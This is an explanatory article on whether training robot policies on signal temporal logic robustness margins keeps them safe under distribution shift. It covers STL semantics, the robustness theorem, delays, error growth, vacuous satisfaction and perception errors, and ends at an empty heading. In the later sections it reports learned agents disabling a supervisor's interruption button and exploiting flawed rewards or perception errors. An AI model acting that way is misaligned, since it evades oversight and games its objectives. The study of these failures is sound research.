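# Whether training on temporal-logic robustness makes learned policies safer outside their training conditions

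## Learned policies, safety requirements over time, and unfamiliar conditions

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how real-valued quantities, such as distances or speeds, behave over time. A recorded run of a system either satisfies an STL formula or violates it. A separate calculation gives the run a robustness margin, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The further the run is from the boundary between the two, the larger the margin's absolute value. For about ten years researchers have used this number to train robots and other automatic controllers, hoping that a controller that learns to keep a wide margin in training will also behave safely in conditions that were rare or absent there. A sceptic would answer that the margin is only one more term in a training score, and that a good training score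 is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Reward, penalty and constraint

Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the system observes its state, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next is the policy, usually a neural network. The sequence of states that the system passes through in one run is a trajectory, and the rewards along it add up to its return. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that the return is

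r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The starting state, the policy's choices and the world's response can all be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the field's standard problem. This average is an awkward target for safety because a disaster in one run out of ten thousand may barely change it, and it doesn't include conditions that training never produced.

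The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. The explanation published with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, shows how this can fail, using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough and the fine stays fixed, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. More generally, training maximises expected return while holding an expected cost below a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy within the limit "feasible".

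Sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer to a constrained problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. The problem is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. If c is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, and neither is the right answer. The penalty fails because the problem is not convex, and neural network training is usually not convex either.

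Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data, and that penalties are not guaranteed to do better. Replacing a penalty with a constraint may therefore answer the objection that the penalty is only soft, but it does not answer the separate objection that the penalty may not generalise.

Even in training, a limit on expected cost constrains only the average over runs, so it permits rare but long violations. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost for each second it spends too close to a person, with a limit of 0.3 units per run on average. A policy that comes too close for one second in three runs out of ten meets the limit exactly, and so does one that stays too close for thirty seconds in one run out of a hundred. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish a limit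 on expected cumulative cost from a limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, and both from safety with probability 1. The chance of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so the robot's limit of 0.3 guarantees only that at most 30% of runs contain a violation. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would guarantee at most 1%. Both guarantees apply only to the conditions over which the cost is averaged.

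### Stating a requirement on a whole trajectory

Many safety requirements can only be checked against a whole trajectory, such as keeping a distance throughout, reaching a place in time, or responding to an alarm before a deadline. For example, a robot two metres from its dock may be early, late or stuck, and its position alone does not show which. An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action. Designers can add a clock or some other memory to the state, but they must still devise a reward whose total over time reflects the requirement. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards and demonstrations cannot define long, composite tasks concisely, and count this among the main reasons for using formal languages in robot learning. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*,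 Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) note that learners exploit badly designed rewards, earning them while doing something unwanted or dangerous. They propose using signal temporal logic (STL) formulas instead.

Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL, and its early uses included checking simulated electronic circuits. It extends linear temporal logic, a language that computer scientists use for stating what programs must do, in which the basic facts are simply true or false at each step. STL lets the basic facts be inequalities on measured quantities and lets the operators carry time limits in seconds. Such an inequality, for example "distance is at least 0.5 m", is a predicate. Formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators about time:

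- "Always", over an interval, holds if the part it governs is true at every moment of the interval.
- "Eventually", over an interval, holds if that part is true at one moment of it or more.
- "Until" joins two parts. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some moment within the interval and p is true continuously up to then.

Papers write "always" as □ or G (for "globally") and "eventually" as ◇ or F (for "finally").

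Consider a wheeled robot in a building with people in it. It must stay at least 0.5 m from people for 30 seconds and come within 1 m of its dock in that time. As an STL formula:

always, from 0 to 30 s: (distance to the nearest person ≥ 0.5 m)
**and**
eventually, from 0 to 30 s: (distance to the dock ≤ 1 m)

If the robot never comes closer than 0.8 m to anyone and reaches the dock at 22 seconds, the formula is true. If it keeps the same distance but waits in the corridor for the full half minute, the formula is false because the robot has not docked in time. If it docks at 15 seconds but passes someone at 0.4 m, the formula is also false, even if the lapse lasted a fifth of a second and the average distance was large, because "always" applies to every moment. The robot does not fully control the outcome, because a person can walk up to it.

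"Until" would express a slightly different requirement. "Stay at least 0.5 m from people until within 1 m of the dock" no longer requires the robot to keep its distance once it arrives, so a run in which it docks at 15 seconds and bumps someone at 20 would pass. "Until" is the basic operator. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* defines "eventually q" as "true until q", and "always p" as "not eventually not p". Operators can also be nested, as in a circuit requirement from the same paper that would be fiddly to write as a reward. A signal's absolute value must always stay below 6, and after each trigger it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

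Definitions differ in small ways that can matter. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) notes that versions of "until" differ on whether p must still hold at the moment q begins. It also defines how to evaluate a recording that stops early. "Eventually" fails if the event has not yet happened, while "always" passes if nothing has gone wrong so far. Under this definition, a robot whose battery dies after 12 seconds, far from any person and from its dock, has met the first half of its formula and failed the second.

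The robustness margin refines this yes-or-no verdict. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) states that a margin above zero implies that the formula holds. The size of the margin reflects how strongly the formula holds.

### What can change between training and deployment

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of deployment. States or conditions that training did not contain, or made very rare, are out of distribution. For the docking robot the differences could be of several kinds:

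- The robot starts from new states, say from the middle of a crowd when its training runs began in an empty hall.
- The dynamics change, so that the same command has a different effect. A wet floor, a heavier load or a worn brake would do this.
- The sensors err. The hall is as it was, but the person-detector reads 20 cm too far or misses people in dark clothing.
- The surroundings are new: another building, with glass walls, prams and children who run.
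- The formula is new, because the operator now wants 1 m of clearance, or docking within 20 seconds.

Kirk and colleagues sort shifts in much the same way, by whether they affect the initial states, the dynamics, the observations or the reward. In their driving example, another city changes the initial states, dusk changes the camera images, another road surface changes the dynamics, and another destination changes the reward. New surroundings usually change several of these together. A change of formula is a different problem, because learning to handle a wet floor does not teach a policy to keep 1 m away. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" for cases in which only the reward differs between training and testing, and "dynamics generalisation" for cases in which only the system's behaviour differs.

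How far new conditions are from the training conditions matters, as well as how they differ. Suppose a robot was trained on floors with medium to high grip, in halls with up to five people. A medium-grip floor in a hall with three people is inside that range, and ice is outside it. If training instead included slippery floors only in empty halls and crowds only on dry floors, a crowd on a slippery floor would be an intermediate case, because the robot would have encountered each factor but not the combination.

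Tests of learned policies cover these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states and 29 the observations, but only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. They explain that rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics. A good record on such benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how a policy handles changes in dynamics, such as different brakes or floors. Kirk and colleagues also argue that no method can generalise without some assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old, because one can always construct new conditions in which everything learned is useless. Any claim that a policy stays safe in new conditions thus needs to specify how those conditions differ from the training conditions.

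### Using the formula in training or during operation

A designer can use the docking formula at different stages. To use it as a training objective, the designer scores each practice run by its margin and builds that score into the reward, the loss or a constraint. A formula used this way is not evaluated after training, so it affects the policy's behavior only through what the policy learned.

A runtime monitor can also evaluate the same formula on the trajectory as the policy runs, without choosing any actions. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish evaluating simulated runs during design from evaluating a real system as it operates, when an alert can prompt a person or another layer of control to correct it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) pairs a reinforcement-learning controller with such a monitor, which computes the margin and uses conformal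 prediction, a statistical method, to allow for forecasting error. Deployment-time enforcement, unlike monitoring, changes what the system does. A shield blocks or replaces actions that a model predicts will lead to a violation, and a barrier-function filter changes each action as little as possible to keep a measure of safety from falling too fast.

A designer can do both, but the stages differ in how much work a changed requirement creates. An operator who wants 1 m of clearance instead of 0.5 m can update a monitor in a moment, though a component that enforces the requirement may need redesign. A policy trained for 0.5 m needs more training, unless its designers built it to take the formula as an input, as some researchers have done.

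Manganaris and colleagues also distinguish methods that encourage a policy to satisfy a formula from methods that try to prove that it does so for every starting state in some set. Training on margins is the first kind. A proof would be stronger, but it depends on a model of the environment, and richer formulas usually require stronger assumptions about that model and the policy.

### The case for training on margins, and the case against

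The hope that margin training yields safety in unfamiliar conditions depends on four premises.

1. A positive margin protects a trajectory, in the sense that a small enough disturbance of it leaves the formula true.
2. The formula still describes the hazard in the new setting.
3. Training produces positive margins in nearly every run.
4. Those margins survive the shift.

The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can establish that a positive margin protects a trajectory. Deciding whether the formula still describes the hazard requires a judgement about the world. Half a metre may be ample for an adult standing still and far too little for a running child, and training on the formula will not reveal the difference. One can measure whether nearly every run has a positive margin, provided one examines the bad runs as well as the average.

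The argument seems weakest in assuming that margins achieved in training will survive a shift in conditions. A margin applies to a recorded trajectory, but a shift affects the policy while it runs, so a robot that kept 0.3 m to spare in training may not be able to absorb a 0.3 m disturbance later. On a wet floor, the robot slides a little, observes something it did not observe in training, chooses a different action, and slides again. The result may be an entirely different trajectory with a different margin.

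The rival view is that training imposes only a soft penalty on violations, and that anything stronger requires enforcement at deployment. A trained policy doesn't check its actions against the formula, so nothing prevents a violation in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) report evidence for a similar view in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight constrained and related training methods on simulated diabetes care and found that policies that met their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on new ones. They conclude that training alone "is insufficient under unseen dynamics", and found that adding a shield recovered much of the lost safety.

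This result is a serious concern for anyone who relies on training, but it does not establish the rival view in its strict form. The training costs were based on predicted glucose risk and limits on how often the controller intervened, so the study applies to STL margins only by analogy. Kwon and colleagues present shielding as a complement to safe training, and their shield is soft, so it lowers the probability of a flagged action but not to zero. The shield also uses a learned model to forecast each patient's glucose, and both that model and the policy can err on a patient unlike those in the training data.

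## What a positive robustness margin guarantees about a perturbed trajectory

The first of the four premises, that a positive margin protects a trajectory, is true and can be proved in a paragraph. But the theorem covers only disturbances to the trajectory itself, not to the forces that produce it.

### How to compute the margin

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) starts with two signals that both meet the requirement that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal meets it easily, but the other only just does, and a little noise makes it fail. Both signals get the same yes-or-no verdict, so the paper defines a number that distinguishes them, using metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler,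 2010) restates the definition for STL.

The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula:

- A predicate of the form f ≥ 0 has the margin f at each moment. For "distance ≥ 0.5 m" this is the distance minus 0.5.
- "Not p" has the margin of p with its sign reversed.
- "p and q" has the smaller of the two margins, and "p or q" has the larger.
- "Always p" has the smallest margin that p takes at any moment of the interval, and "eventually p" has the largest.
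- For "p until q", consider each moment of the interval at which q could take over. Take the smaller of q's margin at that moment and p's lowest margin up to then. The largest of these results is the margin of the whole.

Suppose the docking robot from the previous section makes a run with five readings, spread evenly over its 30 seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
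| Distance to nearest person (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Margin of "distance ≥ 0.5 m" | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance to dock (m) | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Margin of "distance ≤ 1 m" | −5 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The clearance half of the formula uses "always", so its margin is the smallest value in its row, 0.4. The docking half uses "eventually", so its margin is the largest value in its row, 0.7. "And" joins the two halves, so the run's margin is the smaller of the two, 0.4. If the robot had passed someone at 0.4 m instead of 0.9 m, the run's margin would have been −0.1.

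The robot and the person could come closer between the five readings than at any of them. Fainekos and Pappas show that a verdict based on the readings also holds in continuous time if, among other conditions, the signal cannot change by more than the margin between consecutive readings. For example, if the robot and a person approach each other at 2 m/s at most and the robot takes ten readings a second, every moment is within 0.05 s of a reading, so the true clearance can be at most 0.1 m less than the recorded one. With readings 7.5 s apart, it could be up to 7.5 m less, which makes the bound useless. To keep the arithmetic short, the rest of this section treats the five readings as the whole trajectory.

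The definition of the margin uses exact minimums and maximums. Training often uses smooth approximations instead, but *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) points out that with most of them, the sign of the margin no longer shows whether the formula is true.

### The theorem and its proof

The distance between two trajectories here means the largest gap between them at any one instant. If moving the state by some amount changes every predicate's value by at most that amount, then the margins of two trajectories differ by at most the distance between them.

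If a trajectory has a positive margin r, every trajectory that stays less than r away from it at every instant also satisfies the formula. Likewise, if the margin is −r, every trajectory that close violates it. Fainekos and Pappas describe this as a tube of radius r around the trajectory, inside which the formula's truth value cannot change.

To prove the theorem, let ε be the distance between the two trajectories. By assumption, the value of each predicate differs by at most ε between them. Reversing both signs does not change the size of a difference, so "not" preserves the bound. For "and" and "always", take two lists of numbers, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, in which each aᵢ is within ε of bᵢ. If bⱼ is the smallest of the b's, then

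min a ≤ aⱼ ≤ bⱼ + ε = min b + ε.

Swapping the lists gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minimums also differ by at most ε. The same argument works for maximums, and therefore for "or" and "eventually". "Until" combines minimums and maximums, so the bound holds for the whole formula, however deeply its operators nest. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives the same induction in a more general form, in which a predicate's value may change by up to a known multiple of the change in the state.

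The docking robot's distance from a stationary person meets the assumption, because moving the robot by 10 cm changes that distance by at most 10 cm. If the robot strays by up to 0.3 m at every reading while the people stay where they were, it still passes everyone at 0.6 m or more and ends within 0.6 m of its dock. The theorem also applies to recording errors. If no recorded distance is wrong by more than 0.2 m, a recorded margin of 0.4 m means a true margin of at least 0.2 m.

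A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive because it does not show whether the boundary that the trajectory touches satisfies the formula. The margin can also understate how large a perturbation the trajectory tolerates, because it is in general only a lower bound. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0 and the formula requires it always to be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without violating the formula, but the formula's margin is 1 because each of the two predicates has a margin of 1. In a second example, the formula is "always at least 0 or at most 0", which no signal can violate, yet a signal at 0 has a margin of zero. The margin is exact for satisfied formulas that use only predicates, "and" and "always", which includes many plain safety requirements.

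### Units, and people who move

A designer can break the assumption about predicates without noticing. Donzé and Maler state their version of the theorem for changes in the values of the predicates, not for changes in the state, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose the designer writes the clearance requirement in centimetres and leaves the docking requirement in metres. The same runs still satisfy the formula. But the clearance margin goes from 0.4 to 40 while the docking margin stays at 0.7, so the margin of the run, which is the smaller of the two, rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Anyone who reads this as 0.7 m will overestimate how far the robot can safely stray.

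The guarantee becomes correct if the margin is divided by the fastest rate at which any predicate can change with the state (its Lipschitz constant). Here the clearance predicate changes by 100 per metre, so the guarantee shrinks to 0.7/100 m, or 7 mm. That is correct but far too cautious, and expressing both predicates in metres would be better.

The problem is harder when a formula combines different kinds of quantity. Kapoor and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart using a formula that requires the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12° of vertical. As they note, the margin can never exceed 0.1, because that is the most the position predicate can contribute. With the angle in degrees, a centred cart has a margin of 0.1 whether its pole is upright or leans at 11.9°. Fainekos and Pappas avoid arbitrary scaling of predicates by defining each predicate's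 margin as the distance from the current state to the boundary of the region where the predicate holds, but measuring that distance requires choosing how many degrees count as much as one unit of position.

People who move weaken the guarantee in a similar way. The clearance depends on two positions, so if each is off by some amount, the distance between them can be off by twice that. In the docking run, the closest pass was 0.9 m, and the 0.4 m margin covers errors of up to 0.2 m in each position. If the robot and the person are each 0.25 m closer to the other than before, they pass at 0.4 m and the formula fails, although each position has changed by less than the margin. More people in the hall would not make this worse, because the clearance is the distance to the nearest person only.

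The theorem's guarantee covers only trajectories that stay close to a recorded one. In a new building, different people will not stay within 20 cm of where people walked in the training runs, so a wide margin in the old hall does not guarantee clearance in the new one. A policy that learned to keep its distance from people may still do so there.

### Delays

A robot that follows its recorded path slightly late can be far from its recorded position at the same instant. At speed v, a delay of τ seconds displaces it by vτ, so a margin r covers delays shorter than r/v. In the docking run, the robot covers its last 0.9 m in 7.5 s, at 0.12 m/s if its speed is steady, and the docking half has a margin of 0.7 m. It could therefore be up to 5.8 s late and still dock in time. A second robot that covers the same 0.9 m in the final second has the same docking margin, but misses the deadline if it is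 0.8 s late. Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with several signals that have equal margins, one of which barely meets its deadline and fails after a slight shift in time. For a quantity that jumps, such as an alarm switching on, even a tiny delay produces a gap as large as the jump.

They therefore define a second number, the temporal robustness, measured in seconds. For a predicate at a given moment, it is how long the predicate has kept its current truth value, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. Minimums and maximums combine these times through the formula, just as they combine margins. A formula with a temporal robustness of s seconds keeps its truth value if events happen less than s seconds late. A matching definition, based on how long the predicate will keep its current value, covers events that happen early. At 30 s the first robot has been within 1 m of its dock for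 5.8 s, and the second for 0.8 s.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) combine space and time in a single number, the lowest ordinary margin over all delays up to some limit. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, they train policies to make this number large on average. If the limit is 1 s, the first robot scores 0.58 on the docking half and the second scores −0.2.

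But a robot and the people around it are seldom delayed by the same amount. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) notes that Donzé and Maler's two numbers each cover shifts in one direction only, so neither applies when some predicates change early and others late. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) points out that a shift in a predicate may not correspond to any shift in the trajectory. For example, delaying the distance between the robot and a person by 3 s means delaying both of them by 3 s, but in practice the robot leaves late and the person does not wait. The robot then meets people at different points in the corridor, or meets different people. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, in which the whole signal moves, from asynchronous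 ones, in which each part moves by its own amount. The docking robot's 5.8 s of slack protects its deadline, but only an asynchronous analysis would show whether a late start is also safe for the people around it.

### From disturbances to trajectories

The guarantee so far assumes that the size of the deviation is known. When the dynamics change, for example because the floor is wet, that size must be worked out separately from the margin. Fainekos and Pappas state that if disturbances can push the system at most δ away from its nominal trajectory, and that trajectory has a margin larger than δ, then every disturbed trajectory satisfies the formula. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses the margin in this way to bound how well a network satisfies its formula while its behaviour stays within a known set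 around the nominal one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on δ. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most d. Starting from no error, the error is at most d after one step, Ld + d after two, and after n steps

d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = d(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), for L other than 1.

If L is below 1, old errors shrink and the total error never exceeds d/(1 − L), but above 1 the total grows exponentially. The table shows what this means for the docking robot's margin of 0.4 m, assuming the people move exactly as in the recorded run.

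| L | Largest error after 50 steps | Error per step that 0.4 m covers | The same for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.95d | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 1.0 | 50d | 8 mm | 4 mm |
| 1.1 | 1,164d | 0.3 mm | 0.003 mm |

The same margin therefore allows about a hundred times more disturbance per step in the first case than in the third, and doubling the length of the run raises that ratio to more than ten thousand. These figures assume the worst case, in which every new error pushes the same way. Real errors partly cancel, and L varies along the route, so a robot with L above 1 may often do much better, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

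*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines resilience as the largest disturbance a system can tolerate while still satisfying its temporal-logic formula. Das and colleagues compute lower bounds on resilience for STL formulas. In one of their examples, an electric motor tolerates a disturbance of 0.2089 if it must stay in a safe region for 20 seconds, but only 0.0187 if it starts from the same state and must reach a small target region between 15 and 20 seconds. In another, an autonomous car must stay at least 3 m from a fire truck at a crossroads. Their calculation allows the car's speed to be off by up to 2.09 m/s, and in simulation the car hit the truck when the error was 3 m/s.

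These results require a model of the dynamics and a good bound on how errors grow. When Das and colleagues applied a cruder bound to the same motor and safety formula, the disturbance they could certify fell from 0.2089 to about 0.0000000002. Their method is built for linear systems, and for nonlinear ones it holds only near an equilibrium point. A neural-network policy steering a robot through a crowd fits neither case.

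### A policy that reacts to its own deviations

The growth factor L depends on the policy as well as the robot, because the policy's response to a deviation can shrink or enlarge the error. For example, if each step multiplies an error x by 0.9 under a fixed action, and the policy's reaction adds a term u, the next error is 0.9x + u. The factor falls to 0.5 if u = −0.4x but rises to 1.1 if u = 0.2x, in which case the policy destabilizes a robot that was stable under a fixed action.

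Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned policies sometimes have this effect. They trained policies with three standard methods on seven simulated control tasks and measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows. In the calculation above, it would be the logarithm of L. With no policy acting, the exponent was zero in every task. Two of the methods, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, produced negative exponents on the simple tasks, so errors died away. On the four walking and running tasks, all three methods produced positive exponents. In one walking task, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the run clearly different after about 50 steps.

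This sensitivity rules out long-range prediction of the trajectory, so no guarantee can rely on the trajectory staying close to a recorded run. It does not show that the policies were unsafe. The diverging runs stayed within a bounded region, and some circled among high-reward states. If that whole region satisfies a safety formula, the formula holds however chaotic the motion is. Young and Pugeault also reduced the chaos by adding an estimate of the divergence to the training loss, so training can reduce error growth if the objective includes it. Their policies learned from ordinary rewards, and training on STL margins might produce different exponents.

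In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a policy that learns only from recorded demonstrations can be unstable even in a stable system. In the tasks they construct, errors die away both when the system runs by itself and when an expert controls it, but grow exponentially with the length of the run under any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a policy that copies the expert closely enough will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing gave larger errors at first but smaller ones in the end than any of the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. The instability result does not extend to a policy that practises in its environment,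 as in most reinforcement learning, because its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes.

A lasting change in the dynamics is harder still to translate into a deviation, because its effect depends on what the policy does at every step. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, tested a simulated car whose formula required it to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. The learned controller satisfied the formula with the original steering and speed settings but violated it when both changed. A smaller change could cause a violation when a larger one in a different direction did not. On a normalised scale, a change of 0.156 caused a violation, while the lowest margin they found after a change of 0.190 was still 0.130.

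A policy with a wider margin can therefore be more fragile. In the docking calculation, a policy with a margin of 0.4 m and L = 1.1 tolerates 0.3 mm of error per step over 50 steps, while one with half the margin and L = 0.9 tolerates 2 cm per step. Training that compares only their margins will favour the first policy. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead designs controllers to maximise the disturbance they can tolerate, with exact solutions for some linear systems and probabilistic guarantees for more general ones. The method requires a model of the system, which many designers who use reinforcement learning do not have.

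## How a formula can be satisfied without the behaviour being safe

The theorem about margins takes the formula as given. If the formula leaves out a hazard, or describes it correctly for only one building, a policy can satisfy the formula with a wide margin and still hurt someone.

### Clauses that never come into play

Suppose the docking robot must also obey the rule "whenever a person is within 2 m, speed is at most 0.3 m/s". In logic, "if p then q" means "not p, or q", so the rule holds at any moment when nobody is within 2 m or the robot is slow. By the earlier rules for "or" and "always", the margin of a run is

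minimum over time of max(distance − 2, 0.3 − speed).

Here are three runs, assuming that the robot in the first slows down early enough.

| Run | Closest person (m) | Speed at that moment (m/s) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down and passes a person | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drives fast down an empty corridor | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Drives equally fast and meets a person | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

The second run satisfies the rule vacuously. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chip designs, defines vacuous satisfaction as the case where a formula holds but some part of it has no effect on whether it holds. In the empty corridor, the speed limit has no effect. Gurfinkel (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, warns that vacuous results mislead engineers into thinking a system is correct.

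Training on the margin makes the problem worse, because the vacuous run scores thirty times as much as the careful one. Speed cannot fall below zero, so a robot near a person can score at most 0.3, and only by standing still. A robot that avoids people can score as much as the size of the building allows. Rescaling the speed predicate would narrow this gap, but in the empty corridor speed would still affect the score only by changing the robot's position. The policy could finish training without learning to slow down near people. It may have met some early on, but once it avoids them, nothing in the score preserves what it learned about slowing down.

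Avoiding people protects them well where there is room. But in a building with one busy corridor, the robot meets people at close range and has had no training in slowing down for them. The margin of 3 was correct, but it applied to runs in which nobody came within 2 m.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows that learned policies do find routes that satisfy a formula while leaving one of its clauses idle. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If it stepped on a square called "act", it later had to visit another called "reset". Some routes used both squares and others avoided "act", with equal success. Bacchiani counts the reset clause as idle in a successful run if the run would still satisfy the formula were "reset" always false.

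Agents rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula left the clause idle more often than equally successful policies did, by 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents also rewarded for progress towards satisfying it left the clause idle less often, by 0.165. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit. The experiments used small grids and true-or-false formulas, so the figures may not carry over to STL margins, but they show that reward design can affect vacuity even when success rates are the same.

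### Hazards that no predicate mentions

Suppose the new building has a landing where the robot must pass between a standing person and an open stairwell, 1.5 m apart. The docking formula has no predicate about stairs. Halfway across the gap, the robot is 0.75 m from the person, with a clearance margin of 0.25 m. If it drives 10 cm from the edge, the margin is 0.9 m. A policy that has learned to maximise clearance may therefore drive close to the edge.

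Leaving one predicate out of a formula can make it favour unsafe behaviour. In one of Bacchiani's tasks, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, and a button disables the interruption. Agents trained on the task reward alone pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs, while agents trained on a formula that forbade pressing it never did. A formula that required only reaching the goal would have favoured pressing the button, because doing so makes arrival certain.

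Increasing the margin can also worsen behaviour that the formula doesn't cover. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to follow plain-language navigation instructions while satisfying a separate STL formula about its position. They first trained it to imitate runs that satisfied the formula, then tried adding a term that maximised the margin directly.

| Training | Mean margin | Runs satisfying the formula | Runs completing the instructed task |
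|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.49 | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| With the margin term | 1.62 | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| With the margin term doubled | 2.33 | 78.8% | 45.0% |

Doubling the term increased compliance only slightly and greatly reduced task success. Wang and colleagues did better with a method that learns from pairs of satisfying and violating runs, which satisfied the formula in 82.0% of runs and completed the task in 89.0%. The formula here omitted the task, but an omitted safety requirement would have been no better protected.

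A designer may know about a hazard but be unable to write a predicate for it because the robot does not measure the relevant quantity. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) used only formulas about what the agent could observe. In a safety test called Conveyor Belt, agents trained on these formulas averaged 28.7% on a hidden measure of task completion, compared with 61.0% for agents trained on the original hand-written reward. Hand-written rewards can use information that the agent lacks, which may explain part of the gap. In another test from the same set, agents trained on the formulas did slightly better.

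### Predicates that depend on perception

A robot relies on a detector to estimate its distance to the nearest person. A wide margin can compensate for an estimate that is 20 cm off, but not for a person the detector misses. If the required clearance is 0.5 m, the detector misses someone 0.4 m away, and the next person is 6 m away, the robot computes a margin of 5.5 m when the true one is −0.1 m. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it unrealistic to assume perfect recognition of events, partly because environmental conditions affect sensors. Those conditions change when the robot moves to a new building.

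Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, show that policies can also exploit perception errors. They studied reward machines, which track an agent's progress through a task and give rewards as it reaches each stage. In one example, a car must not cross a junction on red but can see only forwards. If the light is usually green, and the system assumes it is green whenever the car cannot see it, the system will treat a car that reverses through on red as not having passed a red light. This gives the car an incentive to reverse through instead of waiting.

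In an experiment with a simulated mining robot, one method treated every dig as an independent chance of finding gold. If the detector gives a square a 30% chance of holding gold, ten digs there raise the robot's estimated chance of having found some to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a second dig in the same square adds nothing, because the square either holds gold or does not. The learned policies usually exploited this error by digging repeatedly in the same square. Li and colleagues largely solved the problem by training a network to estimate the stage of the task from the whole history, though a learned estimator can also err in unfamiliar surroundings.

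Predicates based on perception can work well on real data. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor whose predicates use a neural network's internal representation of what a robot observes. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor failed only once, in an episode where different phases of the task had similar representations.

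### Assumptions that stop holding

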